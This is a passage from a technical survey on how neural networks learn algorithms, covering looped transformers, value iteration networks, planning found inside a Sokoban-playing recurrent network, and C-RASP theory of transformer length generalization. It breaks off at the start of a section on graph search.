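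In both networks, the computation eventually degrades. In the first network, the stored state deteriorates on long inputs. For steps 12 to 19 of a 30-token input, the network got only 5.5% of the next entities right. Replacing only the stored state with the state from a matching 20-token input raised this to 83.6%. In the second network, an entity can remain readable after it has stopped being useful. After extra loops, the researchers could still read one early entity correctly in 96.9% of cases, but the average probability of the correct next entity had fallen from 0.65 to 0.04. Neither network reliably repaired its mistakes. If each step fails with probability h and errors are permanent, the chance of getting through k steps is (1 − h)^k. With a 1% error rate per step, that chance is 75% after 29 steps and 37% after 100.

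In other tasks, the networks gave correct long-range answers without any clear sign of the intermediate steps. One task repeatedly multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number M. Suppose M is 50 and the next input is 10. A running number of 3 gives 31, and 8 gives 81, which also leaves a remainder of 31. The two cases are identical from then on, so a network can get later answers right without distinguishing 3 from 8. When M is prime, different running numbers stay different unless the next input is a multiple of M, so the network has to keep track of the exact number.

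The first network extrapolated to longer sequences for every composite M in the study (25, 30, 35, 40 and 50). Among the primes, it succeeded with 11 but failed with 19 and 29. With M = 50, it answered correctly even though most earlier running numbers were hard to find in its state; they were much easier to find with M = 11. The second network failed on the primes and showed an even larger gap between correct answers and recoverable steps.

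Whether a correct long-range answer comes from faithful step-by-step computation therefore depends on the task. The successful networks mostly compute the intermediate results in order when all of them matter, but a network can skip any that don't. Extrapolation also tends to be easier on tasks that allow such skipping. Weak traces don't prove that a step is absent, because the readouts could have missed steps that the networks encode in an unfamiliar way.

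### Extra loops in language models

Larger looped models benefit much less from running more loops than they were trained with. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained a small language model with two, three or four loops, chosen at random. At eight loops, its prediction error was only slightly above its lowest. *dLoop* (2026) reports similar stability for a language model trained with up to three extra loops. On school mathematics problems, it scored 79.2% with two extra loops, 78.2% with three and 78.4% with five. Varying the number of loops in training can thus keep a model usable when it runs for longer than it did in training, but neither model improved by doing so.

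*SanSi* (2026), a looped decision model trained with eight loops, is a more direct test. Its overall accuracy fell from 72.0% at eight loops to 70.1% at 16. On two kinds of puzzle with longer chains than in training, accuracy barely changed, going from 72.6% to 72.7% on one and from 63.7% to 64.0% on the other. Unlike with mazes, the extra loops didn't help the model handle longer chains.

The computation required for training also keeps the number of loops low. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that looping a model N times in training takes about N times the computation, which could instead be used to train a larger model. They found that the second loop helped most and that the gains from further loops shrank quickly, so their models, which have up to 20 billion parameters, use only two loops.

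## Grid planners: value iteration built in, and planning learned in Sokoban

Researchers had to work out after training which method recurrent maze solvers had learned. Designers can instead build a known planning algorithm into a network and leave only the details to training. They can also train a network with no built-in planner by rewarding it for solving puzzles, then look inside it for a learned one.

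### Value iteration as a convolution

*Value iteration* is a planning algorithm that calculates how good each state is. A state's value is the total reward an agent can collect from there by acting well, with later rewards counting for less. The values usually start at zero, and each round updates every state s:

V_new(s) = maximum over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_old(s′)]

R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the discount factor γ is below 1. If γ were 1, every action had only one possible outcome, and each reward were the negative of an edge's length, this would be Bellman–Ford with the signs reversed, working backwards from the goal.

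Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that on a grid this update is close to an ordinary convolutional layer. The layer receives two maps, one of each square's reward and one of its current value. A convolution then produces one output map, or *channel*, for each action. A square's number in the "right" channel estimates how good it is to move right from there. The square's new value is its highest number across the channels. Applying the layer K times, each time with the latest value map, gives K rounds of value iteration.

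Take a 3×3 grid with the goal in the top right corner and a wall in the centre. Entering the goal earns 10, entering the wall −10 and entering any other square −1, and γ is 0.9. The goal keeps the value 0 because the task ends there. After one round, the two squares next to the goal have the value 10 and all the others −1. In round two, the top left square has two possible moves:

- right: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
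- down: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9

Its new value is therefore 8. This is how round two changes the whole grid:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 → 8 | 10 → 10 | goal |
| Middle | −1 → −1.9 | wall: −1 → 8 | 10 → 10 |
| Bottom | −1 → −1.9 | −1 → −1.9 | −1 → 8 |

Information about the goal moves one square per round, so the bottom left square, four moves away, has to wait until round four for a positive value. The wall square also reaches 8, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere and cannot make one square impossible to enter. Only the penalty keeps routes out of it. (A plain convolution couldn't hold the goal at 0 either.)

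The actual network learns both the rewards and the convolution's weights. A small subnetwork turns a picture of the map into rewards, and a final part uses the channels at the agent's square to choose a move. All the parts train together. The planning part has linear algorithmic alignment because the convolution is linear and the maximum is built in.

### Results on unseen maps

Tamar and colleagues trained their networks to copy optimal moves on maps with randomly placed obstacles, then tested them on new maps of the same size. A run succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle:

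| Map size | Value iteration network | Ordinary convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| 28×28 | 97.0% | 74.2% |

The advantage grows with the size of the map and is larger for whole routes than for single moves. A third network, whose first layer covered the entire map, made slightly fewer errors per move than the value iteration network at 28×28, but it completed only 76.6% of routes. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the value iteration network makes its errors on less important moves.

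Sharing weights between rounds accounts for part of the gain, especially when data is scarce. With a fifth of the 16×16 training data, the network succeeded on 98.2% of maps with shared weights and 91.9% with separate weights for each round. With all the data, the figures were 99.3% and 95.6%. This matches the original alignment theory's prediction that the network would need fewer examples with shared weights.

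The built-in planner helped less on a task that needed little planning. In one experiment, networks followed links through a simplified Wikipedia to find the page that matched a query. The planner used a small graph containing less than 3% of the site. From the home page, where each category link points towards the right topic, the network with the planner succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, compared with 1,025 for a network without one. From random pages, where the route may first have to go back up the tree of categories, the network with the planner succeeded on 346 of 4,000, compared with 304 for the other network.

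### Why the match was not enough on large mazes

Scattered obstacles rarely force long detours, but mazes do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, used mazes of 15×15, 25×25, 35×35 and 100×100 squares. Each size had its own 25,000 training mazes and its own networks, which they tested on new mazes of that size. These are the success rates of the original design and their improved version:

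| Maze size | Shortest route (steps) | Original | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 | 68.4% | 100% |
| 35×35 | 100–200 | 0% | 99.99% |
| 100×100 | 1–600 | 45.1% | 99.98% |
| 100×100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 88.7% |

Route length matters more than map size. Even in 15×15 mazes, the original network never succeeded when the shortest route had more than 30 steps.

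Wang and colleagues blame two weaknesses, the first of which is too little depth. If values spread one square per round, a route of 1,800 steps needs about 1,800 rounds, and networks that deep are hard to train. But extra rounds alone did not help. On the largest mazes, the original network did better with 600 layers than with 5,000.

The second weakness is that the original network's internal model of the world uses the same transition weights at every square of every maze, so it can't represent that a move into a wall fails. The improved version computes separate weights for each square from the 3×3 patch around it, which takes only 324 trainable numbers instead of 36. It also forces each set of weights to add up to 1, as probabilities do. Without this constraint, training failed completely.

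To train 5,000 layers, they also added training signals at intermediate layers. If a maze's shortest route has l steps, every tenth layer from layer l onwards is trained to give the correct move. Adding signals at every layer, regardless of route length, worked worse than adding none. The method therefore requires knowing the length of the shortest route in each training maze.

The new transition weights bring the network closer to real value iteration, in which the effect of an action depends on the state. The original failure was therefore partly due to an incomplete match between the network and the algorithm. It is hard to tell how much of the failure this explains, because the comparison that restored the old weights kept the extra training signals, which the researchers say are harmful when the internal model is weak. The study provides evidence about long routes but not about generalization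 to new maze sizes, because every network was trained and tested on one maze size.

### A general network overtakes the built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a network could learn to play the game from reward alone, with no planning algorithm or model of the game built in.

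Their network, *DRC*, has three convolutional layers with a memory at every square. It runs these layers three times before each move, receives the picture of the level each time, and keeps its memory between moves. A final MLP reads the whole grid and picks the move. The training levels were 10×10, with four boxes and walls on all the outer squares.

Building value iteration into a network helped early in training on a navigation task that suits the algorithm, but not on Sokoban. On the navigation task, which used 32×32 maps, the value iteration network solved 80% of maps after a million training steps, while DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, DRC had reached 99% and the value iteration network 97%. On Sokoban, DRC solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps, compared with 56% for the value iteration network and 92% for an ordinary convolutional network.

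A likely reason for the poor Sokoban result is that the built-in algorithm used the wrong states. A Sokoban state includes the positions of all the boxes. Four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways on an open 8×8 area, but the value iteration network keeps only one value per square. The graph networks that failed at subset sum may have had a similar problem. The value iteration network was also much smaller than DRC, with about 63,000 parameters against two million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

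DRC also solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues gave it extra time to compute by making it wait for up to ten steps before its first move. A recurrent network without the grid structure didn't improve. They called this planning based on DRC's behaviour, but did not look for plans inside the network.

### Finding the plans

Bush and colleagues looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, if any. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans grew more accurate with each pass through the layers.

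Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of DRC and measured how far ahead it plans. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The agent also often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing the agent to wait six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to circle to gain time for planning.

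A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the plans can be read without probes. Each of DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number per square. Of these 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, whose numbers represent future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

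Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network handle two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one once the first box has passed.

### Building and pruning a plan

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 4. The plan is to push right from squares 1, 2 and 3. The first layers activate the "box right" channel near the box and near the target. One set of convolution weights then extends the activation forwards from the box, one square at a time, and another extends it backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. Other weights produce turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These weights are weaker, so the plan turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

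Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers to the path channels. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative numbers back along it, so a path that runs into a wall loses its last squares and then earlier ones. In one 20×20 level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back and weakened this branch, and the other branch grew until it met the path from the box.

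If two routes remain possible, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square until only one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active.

The network usually chooses the shorter route, but its activations don't measure length. It tends to choose the path that connects first, which is normally the shorter one. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The preference for short routes is therefore a side effect of how plans grow.

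The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search in the sense of generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study found rival routes active at the same time and a mechanism that selects between them. It describes the network as a learned optimizer, a type of system that has long concerned safety researchers. The two findings are compatible if the selection is mostly a race between routes rather than a comparison of their predicted values.

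### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can decode information that a network never uses, so all three teams that looked inside DRC also changed its activations. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probes' "never" signal to the short route and a direction signal at the start of the long one. The agent then solved 90% to 99% of the first set and 56% to 81% of the second by the long route, depending on the layer. Random signals of similar strength produced this result in at most 34% of levels.

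In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels that the network can't solve greedily. Editing the box plan made the agent push the box in a chosen alternative direction in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked, because the network tends not to follow edits toward pushes that would ruin the level. Editing the agent's path worked in at most 21% of cases, probably because that path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

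In the 2025 study, researchers edited the path channels. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases. In another test, they erased the information that groups of channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

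They also tested pruning. Where a path had collapsed next to a square with a negative number, they made that number positive. This prevented the collapse 85% of the time in long-term channels but only 49% in short-term ones, where negative numbers also serve other purposes. In the 20×20 level, the same change made the network plan a route through the wall.

### More boxes and larger levels

DRC handles extra boxes well. Guez and colleagues trained it on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels of the same size with up to seven. Its success rate was 3.5% lower with seven boxes than with four. The drop was 18.5% for a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, and 34% for an earlier agent with a built-in simulator of the game. These tests needed no change to the network, but the distances on the grid also stayed the same.

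Larger levels were impossible without surgery, because the final MLP accepts only a 10×10 grid. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the third layer, and fitted a formula that combines their outputs over the whole grid. On ordinary levels, this replacement agreed with the original MLP on 77.9% of moves. They then ran the network on a separate collection of levels, some with more than four boxes:

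| Level size | Solved |
|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 |

The convolutional layers can therefore plan on some grids that were not in the training data, but the success rate falls from 45% to 13%. This fall cannot be attributed to size extrapolation alone, because larger levels may also be harder in other ways and the replacement output adds its own errors.

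A cleaner test used simple zigzag corridors. The network solved them up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards, however long it ran. In 2025, the researchers traced such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. As a rough illustration with an invented figure, a signal that keeps 90% of its strength per square would fall to 35% after 10 squares and 1.5% after 40. Training on 10×10 levels never penalizes this loss. Extra loops can harm looped transformers for a similar reason.

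Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level with the blocked branch, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. In the paper's main text, the factor for the 40×40 result is 1.4, but the appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. In the rough illustration, a factor of 1.2 turns 90% into 108%, so a signal that used to fade would grow, and wrong paths would be harder to prune.

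So training had produced an update step that works on grids larger than 10×10, but its strength was suited to short distances. The researchers could correct the strength only because they already knew which weights extended the plans.

### How much the structure explains

A move in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, and a convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues hypothesized that this shared structure would favour a plan stored square by square. As they predicted, probes that read a single square did almost as well as probes that read the 3×3 patch around it.

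The rest of the explanation came after the discovery. Nobody had predicted from the architecture that DRC would plan from both ends, prune with negative numbers or let directions compete. After seeing the plans, Bush and colleagues suggested that the efficiency of searching from both ends may explain why DRC rivals specialized planners. The 2025 study, also after the fact, explains the many similar channels as a way to move a plan several squares per step, since each layer can extend it by one. Researchers also explained the preference for short routes and the failures on large levels afterwards, but they then tested both explanations by intervening.

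Local, repeated computation also allows other algorithms. Value iteration spreads information only from the goal, and Bansal's recurrent maze solver, also convolutional, learned something very close to dead-end filling. The tasks and training methods differed, so the structure must have narrowed the possible algorithms without determining which one the network would learn.

Repetition within each move seems to matter less than the grid structure. A version of DRC with nine different layers, each run once per move, learned more slowly than the version with three layers run three times, but it reached 94% on medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5%. The nine-layer version was still recurrent because it carried its memory from move to move, but Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a convolutional network with no recurrence. A recurrent network without the grid structure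 solved only 74% of the easier test levels.

The 2025 team found similar path channels and extension weights in four more DRC networks that they trained from different random starting points, so these features are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all five networks have the same architecture and play the same game. The account also doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

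## Which algorithms fit the structure of a standard transformer

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run for longer on larger problems the way the maze and Sokoban networks can. But it can apply the same weights to an input of any length. If some setting of the weights solves a task at every length, a transformer that learns this setting from short inputs will also be right on long ones. Researchers have therefore tried to work out which tasks have such a solution and whether training finds it.

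### The original conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short program can solve the task at every length using only operations a transformer can easily perform. They made this more precise by defining RASP-L, a simplified version of the earlier programming language RASP. A transformer can carry out each line of a RASP-L program in at most one layer. RASP-L has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows only simple operations on positions. For example, a program can move to the next or previous position, but it can't calculate the middle of the input.

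The conjecture also requires the training examples to be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

One task was to count from one number to another, so the correct answer for 2 and 5 is 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program can output the first number and then keep adding 1 to its latest output until it reaches the second. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost always right at length 100. Transformers trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all, as the condition on the data would suggest. Sorting, finding the most frequent symbol and copying a string without repeated symbols also have short programs, and transformers generalized on all three. They failed on addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, for which the researchers couldn't write a simple program. On addition and parity, they did no better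 than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training.

Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to change how addition problems are written. Carrying starts from the last digit, but a language model normally writes the first digit first. Matching the digits of two numbers also requires arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L does not allow. The researchers therefore labelled each digit with its place and reversed the answer, so that 54 + 37 became a5 b4 + a3 b7, with the answer b1 a9. Once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most runs added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole number. With the answer in the usual order, the program is much longer, and transformers failed on long carries until the training data included more of them.

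These experiments supported the conjecture but didn't prove it. RASP-L also lacked a complete formal definition, so failing to find a program might only mean that nobody had thought of one.

### A language of counting and comparison

Yang and Chiang (2024) defined a related language, C-RASP, in *Counting Like Transformers*. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying what transformers of this kind can do. At each position i of the input, a C-RASP program calculates counts and true-or-false values. It can check which symbol is at position i, count the positions up to i where a condition holds, add and subtract counts, compare two counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not".

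This program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

A(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold an a

B(i) = number of positions j ≤ i that hold a b

M(i) = not (A(i) ≤ B(i))

The answer is the value of M at the last position. On the string abbaa, the program gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
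| M | true | false | false | false | true |

Attention suits this program because it can count by averaging. Suppose the token at position i attends equally to itself, every earlier token and a start marker, and each a contributes 1 while everything else contributes 0. The result is A(i)/(i + 1). In the example, the averages at position 5 are 3/6 for the a's and 2/6 for the b's. They have the same divisor, so an MLP can compare them instead of the counts.

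The program is the same for strings of any length, but the difference the MLP must detect shrinks as the string gets longer. In a string of 999 symbols, one extra *a* makes a difference of only 1/1,000. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the MLP can compute an exact step function, which real transformers can only approximate.

Programs can also count the positions at which an earlier comparison was true. To check whether brackets match, a program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The brackets match if this count is zero and the final totals are equal.

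### Why parity has no program

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of a's. A C-RASP program could check whether the count is 1, 3 or 5, but it can list only finitely many numbers, and C-RASP has no operation for the remainder after division by 2. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proved that no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length.

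Their proof starts with strings that contain only a's. Before any counting, every condition gives the same answer at all positions. Now suppose that the conditions at some level of the program have stopped changing by position n. From then on, a count of the positions that meet such a condition either grows by 1 at every step or stays the same. A comparison of these counts at position i therefore comes down to whether

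c₁ × (i − n) + c₂ ≥ c

for some constants c₁, c₂ and c. The left side follows a straight line, so the answer changes at most once more and then stays fixed. The same argument applies to the next level of counting, and so on. Every program therefore ends up accepting all sufficiently long strings of a's or rejecting all of them, while parity changes with each additional a.

Knowing which positions are even would solve this special case, but not parity in general. Suppose the a's are evenly spaced, with b's between them, and the spacing is a multiple of every period the program uses. The program then cannot distinguish one a from another, so the earlier argument applies again.

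### What the theorem promises

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner sees the correct output for every possible input of up to n/2 symbols. It considers all transformers that accept up to n symbols and fit these examples perfectly, and picks one, Tₙ, whose complexity R is almost as low as possible:

R(Tₙ) ≤ (lowest R among the transformers that fit) + 1/n

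R increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the size and precision of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends only on position. If a C-RASP program computes the target function, then for every n above some length N₀, Tₙ is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols, twice the length it learned from.

The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms fall below any given level of complexity. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some input length, so training on long enough inputs rules them all out. The penalty on position-based attention is needed because two distant positions may never occur together in training. Without the penalty, the learner could choose a network that links them by accident.

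The theorem has a converse for a class of functions that includes everything in C-RASP and may be larger. For a function outside this class, the learner will fail if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs, though it might still succeed on inputs twice the training length.

Copying arbitrary strings is outside the class. If we cut an input of 2N symbols in half, a function in the class can pass only about C × log N bits of information from the first half to the second, where C is a constant. Copying a string of N arbitrary bits requires passing N bits, which exceeds C × log N for large enough N, whatever the constant is. Addition is also outside the class, since adding zero to a number copies it.

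The guarantee also depends on how the transformer represents positions. With no position encodings, it covers plain C-RASP programs. With a learned encoding for each position, it also covers programs that refer to a position a fixed distance back or to a repeating pattern, such as every second position. Copying a string without repeated symbols requires looking one position back, and in the experiments transformers generalized on this task only with position encodings. The team shifted each training example by a random amount to train the encodings for later positions. The guarantee doesn't cover rotary encodings, which are common in large language models.

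It also gives no guarantee about gradient descent, which uses only a sample of the inputs, may not fit them perfectly and does not minimize the penalty R. However, Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary random initialization keeps position-based attention weak in wide networks, so standard training may have a bias similar to the one created by part of R.

The theorem also doesn't specify how large N₀ is. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length from a program's size, even for programs with only two levels of counting. Such programs can encode equations, accepting a string only if it represents a whole-number solution. If we could compute a limit on length, we could decide whether any such equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that limit, but mathematicians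 have proved that no general method can decide this. For a restricted version of C-RASP, which matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, a computable limit exists. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

These are worst cases, and simple programs such as comparing a's and b's need much shorter strings. The length of the training examples can still matter more than the size of the model. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers led to some success with 60-digit ones.

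### Tests on simple languages

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages, allowing the programs to use position information, and proved that no such programs exist for the other four. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on all 13 languages that have programs and on none of the other four. The results on the algorithmic problems also matched the theory. The team chose network sizes and training settings partly by performance at lengths up to 100, so only the results at lengths 101 to 150 are independent of those choices.

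One of the four failures is a simple memory task, in which a program must determine whether a door that starts closed is open after a list of "open", "close" and "wait" commands. If "open" and "close" strictly alternate, starting with "open", a C-RASP program can compare their counts. If the same command can occur several times in a row, the answer depends on whether "open" or "close" came last, and no C-RASP program can determine this for lists of every length. A recurrent network only has to store one bit. Predicting the result of a long plan involves many such questions, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) extends C-RASP to plan checking.

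In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (August 2026) determined exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program without position information. They also gave an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given language has one, so the prediction no longer depends on someone finding a program.

It can be hard to guess which languages have a C-RASP program. The language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has one, but the language built from ab and aabb does not. The difference shows up in a score that rises by 1 for each a and falls by 1 for each b. In the first language, every bbaa block takes the score through −1 twice, and the next symbol must be b on the way down and a on the way up. A program can distinguish these cases by counting, because the number of visits to −1 minus twice the number of visits to −2 is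 1 on the way down and 0 on the way up. In the second language, the score is 1 after the first a of either block, when either symbol can follow, and again after the third symbol of aabb, when only b can follow. No C-RASP program can always distinguish these two cases. Trained transformers also performed very differently on the two languages.

The team trained small transformers on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The networks had to name the machine's state after every symbol. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training range, while on the others it usually collapsed soon after length 50. Ten times as much training data didn't change this pattern, and neither did training on strings of up to 200 symbols from 50 more complex languages.

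None of the older language classes in the study predicted the results better than C-RASP. The narrowest class left out many languages on which transformers generalized, and broader classes included languages on which they failed. An earlier study concluded that transformers fail outside the narrowest class, but it tested only three languages outside that class and inside C-RASP.

For each language, the team chose the settings with the best accuracy on the longest test strings, then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to find five runs that were perfect at the training lengths. The main results show the best of these runs. The successes therefore show that training can find a general solution, but they are little evidence of how often it does. The failures are more convincing because they occurred even though this selection favored success.

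*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) contains a possible counterexample. C-RASP can compare only weighted sums of counts, so it can't express a rule such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's". Transformers trained on this rule and on versions with higher powers classified 94% to 97% of the strings in the generalization set correctly. They scored 95% on the version without a power, which C-RASP can express. Giving one yes-or-no answer per string is a more lenient test than giving the correct state at every position, so these networks may have learned only a good approximation. But the result suggests that accuracy doesn't have to collapse suddenly when a rule has no C-RASP program.

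### Does pretraining remove the limits?

Most of these transformers learned a single task from scratch. Large language models first train on huge amounts of text, which might teach them methods that a small network would not find. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Born a Transformer*, using ten retrieval and copying tasks.

In the retrieval tasks, a model receives a string and a query symbol and must return one of the query's neighbours. In the string k m r m t, the symbol to the right of the first m is r, and the symbol to the right of the last m is t. With position information, C-RASP has programs for retrieval when the query occurs only once or when the task asks about its first occurrence. It has none for the last occurrence, which is essentially the same as the door problem. For copying, it has programs only if no symbol repeats. The theory treats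 left and right retrieval as equally hard, and likewise forward and backward copying.

The first tests used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, with strings of 10 to 50 symbols and examples in the prompt. The results did not follow the theory's division. All the models did better to the right than to the left, and better forwards than backwards. They copied strings with repeated symbols forwards almost perfectly, although this task has no program, and did poorly at retrieval from the first occurrence, which has one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns inputs longer than those in training, and 50 symbols is very short for a language model.

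The predicted weakness did appear in longer texts. When the models copied about 500 tokens of randomized placeholder Latin, their errors began almost exclusively at tokens that were followed by different tokens in different parts of the text. At those points, looking up what followed the current token last time is not enough to continue correctly. The analysis covers only copies of roughly the right length, so it shows how nearly correct copies go wrong but doesn't measure how often copying fails.

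In the most direct test, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using inputs of up to 100 symbols, then tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols. Its accuracy stayed perfect on all six tasks that have a program and fell on all four that don't. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the attention heads that look up the symbol before an earlier occurrence, which pretraining had left weak. Removing these heads reduced accuracy on backward copying to zero and left forward copying intact.

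In this model, pretraining affected which skills were easy to bring out but did not remove the limits on length. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards and the Llama and Qwen models are from 2024. Veitsman and colleagues also leave open whether the limits matter in practice for a model already trained on very long inputs.

### Fewer examples or longer inputs

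Algorithmic alignment and the C-RASP theory both use how well a network's structure fits a task to predict what the network will learn. The original alignment measure concerns how many examples the network needs for problems like those in training, while the C-RASP theorem concerns whether a single solution works at every length and doesn't give a number of examples. A transformer can do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, it can easily learn to copy strings with repeated symbols at the lengths it trains on and still fail on longer ones.

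C-RASP has more in common with linear algorithmic alignment, the stricter condition for extrapolation. In both, success outside the training range depends on which operations are built into the architecture. A graph network that computes minimums can extend Bellman–Ford to larger graphs, and attention, which computes averages, can extend counting to longer strings. One can also prove that a task has no C-RASP program, whereas a poor alignment score does not rule out any task.

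Neither theory shows that a trained network runs the algorithm. Zhou and colleagues stated that they were not claiming the learned weights would resemble their programs, and the later theorem guarantees only that the outputs are correct.

The predictions also apply only to a particular architecture. Standard transformers fail at parity on strings just longer than those they were trained on, but the recurrent networks with recall and progressive training generalized to much longer strings. For planning, the theory suggests that a single-pass transformer could keep track of a long list of actions if counts are enough to determine the resulting state. It should become unreliable on longer lists if it has to track the latest of many changes. Its fixed depth separately limits how far it can trace connections through a graph.

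## Search within a single forward pass: graphs and chess

A standard transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps has to complete any search in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers. Attention can copy information between any two tokens, however far apart their nodes are in the graph, which allows the search to advance much faster than one step per layer. At one step per layer, a network with 12 layers could look no more than 12 steps ahead.

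### Doubling the reach with every layer

Take a chain of nine nodes that runs from A to B to C and so on up to I, with one token per node. At the start, each token stores only the next node in the chain. In every layer, each token looks up the farthest node in its set and adds that node's set to its own:

| | Set at A | Set at C | Set at E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | D | F |
| After one layer | B, C | D, E | F, G |
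| After two layers | B to E | D to G | F to I |
| After three layers | B to I | D to I | F to I |

In the third layer, A's set gains four nodes at once, because E's set already contains them. Bellman–Ford would need eight rounds to get from A to I. With the faster method, L layers cover 2^L steps, so 20 layers could in principle search more than a million steps ahead, but each token needs room for a set that may include most of the graph.

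The simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyzed triples its reach in each layer. A node can copy from every node whose set overlaps its own. If all sets extend r steps, two nodes with overlapping sets can be 2r steps apart, and the copied set extends another r steps, for a total of 3r.

An ordinary graph network can't jump ahead like this because its messages travel only along edges. Its structure matches Bellman–Ford more closely than a transformer's does, but a transformer's structure suits an algorithm that needs far fewer rounds.

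### A small transformer that learned to search

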